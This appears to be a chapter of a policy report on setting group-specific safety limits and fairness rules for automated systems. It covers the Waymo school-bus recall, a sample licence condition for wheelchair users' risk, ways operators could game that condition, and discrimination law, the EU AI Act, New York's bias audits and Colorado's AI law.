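A Waymo case shows how these arrangements work when children are at risk. In September 2025, video from Atlanta showed a Waymo robotaxi driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off and had its red lights flashing and stop arm out. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation in October.

In Austin, Texas, school bus cameras had recorded more cases. The school district wrote to the company in November that Waymo vehicles had illegally passed buses 19 times since the school year began. At least five of these incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when buses were picking up and dropping off children, but the company declined.

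In early December, NHTSA sent Waymo a detailed demand for information, and two days later the company announced a recall of about 3,000 vehicles. The recall was a software update, so no vehicles had to return to a workshop. The district reported further violations after the update. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot impose penalties, opened its own investigation.

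People outside Waymo made the problem public with video and bus-camera footage. The federal crash-reporting order did not require the company to report these incidents, because no vehicle had hit anyone. NHTSA could compel Waymo to provide information and could have ordered a recall if it found a safety defect, but there was no federal operating licence for it to suspend. The school district had the best evidence but could not restrict the vehicles. The recall came about 11 weeks after the Atlanta incident and did not end the violations.

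A limit on deaths or injuries would not have helped, because Waymo said the incidents had caused no injuries. The 19 violations also do not prove that the company's vehicles were worse than human drivers, who also pass stopped buses illegally. The case for acting was that the same software could repeat the mistake at any bus stop, and that waiting for a child to die was an unacceptable way to measure the risk. A licence for such a fleet therefore needs a trigger that works before anyone is hurt, and evidence from outside the company should count towards it.

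### A sample licence condition

The following hypothetical condition for Design 3 would protect wheelchair users. A full licence would need similar conditions for children and other vulnerable groups.

1. Cap: the operator must keep wheelchair users' yearly risk of death from the fleet at or below 40 per million, their risk under human driving.
2. Monitoring: each month, an independent reviewer takes a random sample of 10,000 encounters in which a vehicle was on course to hit a wheelchair user. The reviewer counts late responses, in which the vehicle began to brake or steer away less than three seconds before it would have reached the person.
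3. Trigger: the restriction below applies after 20 late responses in one month's sample, 145 in a calendar year's samples, or three confirmed reports from the public in one month of vehicles failing to give way to wheelchair users.
4. Restriction: within 24 hours, the operator must limit its vehicles to 10 mph near crossings and on streets without kerb ramps.
5. Deadline: the operator has five days to report the likely cause and 30 days to show, with a new sample, that it has corrected the fault. If it fails, the regulator suspends the fleet on the streets where the late responses happened.

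The trigger numbers are based on the assumption that Design 3 normally responds late in 1 of every 1,000 such encounters, or about 10 times in each monthly sample. At that rate, chance alone would produce 20 or more late responses in a monthly sample about once every 24 years. If a faulty update tripled the rate, about 98% of monthly samples would contain at least 20.

The yearly trigger is meant to detect smaller increases. If late responses and deaths rise in proportion, a fleet exactly at the cap would have about 160 late responses in a year's samples, compared with 120 normally. Such a fleet would reach 145 in nearly 90% of years, while a fleet at the normal rate would do so in less than 2%.

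Detecting a fault from collisions would take much longer than detecting it from the monthly sample. Suppose a fault triples wheelchair users' risk from 30 to 90 per million, and 40% of collisions with them are fatal. The city would wait 16 months on average for a third collision, during which the fault would cause about 0.8 extra deaths. If the monthly sample revealed the fault and the operator corrected it within the deadline, there would be about 0.1 extra deaths, even if the speed limit had no effect.

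The condition starts with a speed restriction because suspending the whole fleet would bring back human drivers. With this fault, a month's suspension would prevent about 0.04 deaths among wheelchair users but add about 0.87 among everyone else. An operator that knew this might doubt that the regulator would suspend the fleet. A restriction on particular streets is a more believable threat, and imposing it would cause fewer deaths.

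### How an operator might game the condition

An operator could satisfy the wording of this condition without making wheelchair users safer. A regulator should expect at least five tactics:

- Relabelling: the operator records some wheelchair users as ordinary pedestrians, which removes the hardest cases from the sample. Drawing the sample from all footage would prevent this.
- Token responses: the software touches the brakes whenever it sees a faint shape, so the response counts as early although the vehicle barely slows. The condition should count only responses strong enough to avoid a collision.
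- Avoidance: vehicles stay away from a rehabilitation hospital and the surrounding streets. This lowers the fleet's risk to wheelchair users but also deprives them of the service, so the operator should have to report where it refuses to drive.
- Selective improvement: the developer trains the software on common wheelchairs and neglects rare types, which barely affect the average. Reviewing extra encounters with rare types, and reporting them separately, would expose this.
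- Resetting the count: the operator releases a new software version shortly before the yearly total reaches 145 and argues that the old results no longer apply. The count should continue across versions unless the regulator agrees to restart it.

Penalties for dishonesty are also necessary, because the operator controls the footage. *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, by the transport research company TRL, proposes that Britain's in-use regulator could seek criminal prosecution if a manufacturer or operator misled it, for example by withholding data. But most of these tactics involve no false statement, so prosecution would not stop them. The regulator would need the power to revise the condition when it found a loophole, without waiting for the licence to expire.

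## Enforcing fairness criteria through discrimination and AI law

Regulators enforce licences, whereas discrimination law often lets people who are put at a disadvantage sue. However, legislators wrote most of that law for decisions about jobs, housing and services, and it is poorly suited to cases of physical injury.

### When unequal error rates become unlawful

Indirect discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate impact, is the relevant concept for software that often fails to recognise wheelchair users. It covers a practice that applies to everyone but puts one protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The claimant does not have to prove intent to discriminate. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or disability. The software doesn't usually do this, because the developer applies the same program to everyone.

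The US doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a power company required a high-school diploma or test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than white applicants, and the company couldn't show that they had anything to do with doing the work well. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991. A case has up to three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice has a disproportionate effect on a protected group.
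2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar defence. The defendant must show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

If these tests applied to Design 1, the self-driving fleet that cuts total deaths but triples the risk to wheelchair users, the developer would have a legitimate aim. The case would then depend on whether there was a reasonable alternative. Wheelchair users could point to Design 3, which is safer for them but causes 0.57 more deaths a year in the city. Neither country's law specifies how much extra harm makes an alternative unreasonable, so a judge would have to decide. If Design 3 existed only in the developer's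 laboratory, the claimants might never find out about it.

The claimant normally has to be someone the practice put at a disadvantage. Claimants can sometimes sue the software company, not just its customer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who said employers had rejected him more than 100 times sued the company that supplied their recruitment software. In 2025 a federal judge in California let the case go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over.

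### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, the US agencies that enforce employment discrimination law adopted a rule of thumb for the first step. They generally treat a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. For example, if an employer interviews 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the ratio is 0.7, which is below 0.8.

The four-fifths rule is unreliable for small groups. If ten men and ten women apply and the employer hires five men and three women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.6. Hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8, which satisfies the rule. With large groups, the rule can miss a real disparity. If 20,000 men and 20,000 women apply and the employer selects 50% of the men and 42% of the women, the ratio is 0.84, although the employer has selected 1,600 fewer women. The agencies' guidelines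 allow exceptions for both problems.

For rare harms, the result depends almost entirely on whether the assessor counts the people who escape the harm or the people who suffer it. Under Design 1, 999,880 of every million wheelchair users are not killed each year, compared with 999,995 of every million adults. The ratio is 0.9999, so the fleet passes easily, although wheelchair users are 24 times as likely to be killed.

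The National Physical Laboratory's 2025 results for police face-matching software also pass. The software avoided false matches at rates of 94.5% for Black people and 99.96% for white people, a ratio of 0.95.

If the rule were applied to deaths instead, no group's death rate could be more than 1.25 times another's. Of the three designs, only Design 2 would pass, and it kills 18 people a year. The four-fifths rule is therefore a poor basis for a safety limit in either form.

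### Passengers, pedestrians and people on camera

Discrimination law usually covers particular relationships, such as between an employer and an applicant or a business and its customers. A robotaxi company that refused to carry wheelchair users would be discriminating against people who wanted its service. The Equality Act's rules on services probably don't protect a pedestrian hit by one of the company's vehicles, because the pedestrian hasn't asked the company for anything. US laws on employment, housing and lending don't cover the pedestrian either.

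An injured pedestrian can still claim compensation under ordinary accident law. But that claim concerns one collision, and the pedestrian can win or lose it without anyone asking whether the software endangers a whole group.

Bystanders have more protection when the operator is a public body. The Equality Act covers public functions such as policing, so someone whose face a police camera scans in the street may be able to claim indirect discrimination. A bystander probably could not bring that claim against a private robotaxi company.

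The Equality Act's rules on services and public functions also leave a gap for children, because they don't cover age discrimination against people under 18. A child could complain of race or disability discrimination, but not that software performs worse for children.

The more promising route for pedestrians is the public sector equality duty, another part of the Equality Act. It requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity, and it has no general exclusion for children. Ministers are public authorities, so the duty applies when they authorise a self-driving vehicle. If a minister authorised one without asking how it performed around disabled people, a disabled pedestrian could ask a court to review the authorisation. The company could lose its permission to operate, even though it would not be the defendant.

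### What the South Wales Police case decided

The argument for such a challenge rests mainly on the Court of Appeal's decision in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times at public events, comparing an estimated 500,000 faces with watchlists of 400 to 800 people. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was near the cameras on two of these occasions, challenged the practice. He lost in 2019 but won on three of his five grounds of appeal.

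Two of the successful grounds concerned privacy and data protection. The third was that the force had breached the equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. Bridges did not claim that the software was biased, and the court noted that there was no clear evidence that it was. It held that this lack of evidence did not excuse the force, because the duty exists to stop authorities from overlooking such information.

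The judgment confirmed several principles about the duty:

- The authority must fulfil it before adopting a policy and for as long as the policy continues.
- If the authority lacks relevant information, it must try to obtain it.
- The authority cannot delegate the duty to someone else.
- The duty requires reasonable steps, not the impossible.
- Once the authority has properly considered the effect on equality, it decides how much weight to give that effect.

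The Court of Appeal also rejected excuses that developers and operators of other AI systems might use. The force argued that two people, including a police officer, had to agree before anyone acted on a match. The court replied that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying strangers. The manufacturer had refused to reveal details of the software for commercial reasons. The court called the refusal understandable but held that it did not release the force from its own duty.

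The third excuse was a police officer's analysis of past matches, which found virtually no difference by race or gender. The force had immediately deleted the images of everyone the software did not match, which protected their privacy but meant that nobody knew how many people from each group had been scanned. Without those numbers, the analysis could not show whether false matches were more common in one group.

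In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) discuss whether the government or the person affected should have to test for bias and prove it. They welcome the guidance in the judgment in Bridges's case, which makes the authority responsible for testing. This is sensible because someone in Bridges's position has no access to the software.

However, the duty concerns how an authority reaches a decision, not what it decides. The court referred to "unacceptable bias" without saying how large a gap in error rates would be unacceptable. A police force that measured a large gap, considered it seriously and used the software anyway might satisfy the duty. Wilding and Boffey reported that police forces had lobbied to use a system known to be biased. Someone wrongly matched by such a system could still claim indirect discrimination, but would have to answer the force's justification.

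The judgment also bears on how to weigh individual against total harm. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020), the court assessed whether the interference with privacy was proportionate by weighing the expected public benefits against the effect on Bridges alone, without adding the effect on the other people whose faces the police scanned. It found the effect on Bridges minor and rejected this ground of appeal. Applied to physical risk, this method would favour a fleet that imposed a small extra risk on each of a very large number of people, which is what a societal limit is meant to control.

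The judges hoped that other forces would do everything reasonable to make sure their software had no racial or gender bias. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legislation and an independent watchdog for police use of the technology. That legislation could set a numerical limit on unequal error rates, which the court did not do.

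### Acceptable risk under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts duties on the provider, the company that develops a system. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. These are either systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and biometric identification, or AI safety components in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

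The European Commission's *Article 9* requires a provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined in advance.

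The article sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk and doesn't require the risk to be acceptable for each group, so much depends on how the provider describes its hazards. If the provider lists "failure to recognise a wheelchair user" as a separate hazard, that risk has to be acceptable by itself, but if it lists only "failure to recognise a pedestrian", good results for adults can hide poor results for everyone else. Providers must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups, but the article does not specify what they must do if it is.

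*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links acceptable remaining risk to the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle. Unlike ALARP, Article 9 does not mention disproportionate cost. It refers to technical feasibility, but only for risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information. Until courts or standards settle what Article 9 means, a provider could argue for either a strict or a lenient reading.

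### Bias in data and the use of sensitive information

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and have suitable statistical properties for the groups on which the system will be used.

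Representative data can still contain too few members of a small group. A dataset of 10,000 pedestrians that matched the invented city would include only 100 wheelchair users, with perhaps a handful using each unusual type of chair. A developer that wanted to detect wheelchair users as well as other pedestrians would probably need more examples of them than a representative sample contains. Article 10 regulates the data and the developer's checks but does not require equal error rates.

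To check for bias, a developer often has to know who belongs to which group. EU data-protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity and health but not age or sex. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, moved the exception for bias checks from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extended it to more companies. Under Article 4a, providers of high-risk systems may use this data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to several conditions:

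- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The provider pseudonymises the data, limits its reuse and controls who can see it.
- The provider does not pass it to anyone else.
- The provider deletes it once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- The provider records why it needed the data.

The article gives the same permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, but does not require them to check for bias. National Law Review reports that the EU's data-protection bodies recommended in January 2026 that any such use be strictly necessary and clearly limited.

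These safeguards are reasonable, but two of them make the results harder to check. The provider can't share the data, so an outside auditor may be unable to examine it. The provider may also have deleted the data by the time a later software version brings the bias back, and collecting it again for a small group could take years.

### Later deadlines and missing standards

The main duties on high-risk systems are not yet in force. The Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, and the amending regulation, adopted on 8 July 2026, set the new dates:

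| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products listed in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official European standard, known as a harmonised standard, can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked for these standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. So no harmonised standard yet specifies how much remaining risk is acceptable or how to measure bias.

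In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the amendment's changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but the delay also matters to people who want more protection, because the duties on those systems will not apply for another 12 to 16 months.

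A grace period could extend the wait. A provider that lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This would give a company with a biased product a reason to release it early and then avoid significant design changes.

### How the Act treats vehicles

Most of the Act, including Articles 9 and 10, does not apply directly to self-driving vehicles. Cars belong to a group of products, listed in Section B of Annex I, that remain under their own safety laws. For high-risk systems in these products, only the Act's classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and some final provisions apply.

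The Act's high-risk requirements can still affect vehicles indirectly. *Article 109* requires the European Commission to take them "into account" when it adopts certain future rules on vehicle safety, and *Article 107* does the same for the general law on vehicle approval. The Commission could use these provisions to require manufacturers to test for bias against children or wheelchair users. But taking a requirement into account is weaker than applying it, and neither article sets a deadline. For machinery, which the 2026 amendment moved into the same group, the Commission must adopt equivalent requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

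The exclusion also seems to cover Article 4a. If so, a vehicle developer would need another legal basis under data-protection law to record which pedestrians used wheelchairs, since that could count as health data. Companies whose systems are most likely to injure people would then have less legal certainty about testing for bias than companies that make recruitment software.

### New York City's bias audits

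New York City has required fairness measurements by law the longest. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, which is the same ratio used in the four-fifths rule.

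The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can keep using its tool, although publishing that figure might invite a lawsuit. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor could therefore leave out a group as small as the invented city's wheelchair users even if the law covered disability.

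For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An employer without a published report hasn't necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and lets each employer decide whether its own tool qualifies. That discretion makes violations very hard to detect from outside.

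The city did little to find violations. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Relying on complaints works badly when people don't know that software affected them, as may be true of a pedestrian whom a vehicle detected dangerously late.

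### Colorado's replacement law

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad US state law against algorithmic discrimination. It would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. According to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), the state repealed and replaced the law on 14 May 2026, before it took effect, and companies must comply with the new version from 1 January 2027.

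PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the state's new law as focusing less on the technology and more on its real-world outcomes. Revised draft rules that the state attorney general published in October 2026 would require meaningful human review. The Court of Appeal in London did not accept human review as a substitute for testing.

The attorney general has promised to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least 12 months after the final rules before any duties apply. Consumer and privacy groups, including EPIC, have asked for stronger rules. The promised focus would miss most of the problems that fairness criteria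 can reveal, because developers rarely intend their software to work badly for a particular group.

The start date for enforcement is also uncertain. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement has been suspended after Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026.

### US federal policy on disparate impact

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to avoid using the doctrine as far as the law allows. The agency that enforces employment discrimination law then told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, which include many police forces. Private individuals cannot bring these funding-related claims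 in the department's place, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that they have no right to sue under such rules.

The administration also opposes state laws on the subject. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a July 2026 federal proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

An executive order cannot repeal an Act of Congress, so workers and job applicants can still bring disparate-impact cases themselves. But they must now pay for the statistical evidence that a federal agency might once have gathered. Groups that are small, poor or unaware of the software are the least likely to obtain it.

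### Comparison with safety licensing

The last column of the table assumes a licence that sets a risk limit for each vulnerable group, like the sample condition for Design 3. Current vehicle law in Britain, the EU and the United States does not set such limits.

| | Discrimination law | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Safety licence with group limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what | The claimant shows that a practice disadvantages a protected group, and the defendant then has to justify it. Under Britain's equality duty, a public authority must show that it made proper enquiries | The provider shows that the remaining risk is acceptable and that it has checked its data for bias | The developer shows that each listed group's risk is within its limit |
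| Evidence needed | Outcomes for each group, which the defendant often holds or has never collected | Risk assessments, data checks and tests against thresholds that the provider chose | Exposure, detection and injury figures for each group |
| Can it stop deployment beforehand? | Rarely, because most claims follow harm, though a court can review a public authority's decision to approve a system | Yes, but for most Annex III uses no outside body checks the provider's assessment first | Yes, because the system cannot operate without a licence |
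| Groups covered | People with protected characteristics, mainly as workers, customers or users of public services | Anyone at risk, with special consideration for under-18s and vulnerable groups, but vehicles are mostly outside the Act | Any group the regulator lists, including people pushing bicycles |
| How a company can evade it | Collect no data on groups, or claim that a person made the decision | Define hazards broadly, describe the system as low-risk, or sell one unit before the deadline | Mislabel victims, avoid places where a group is common, or improve only the cases that the regulator samples |
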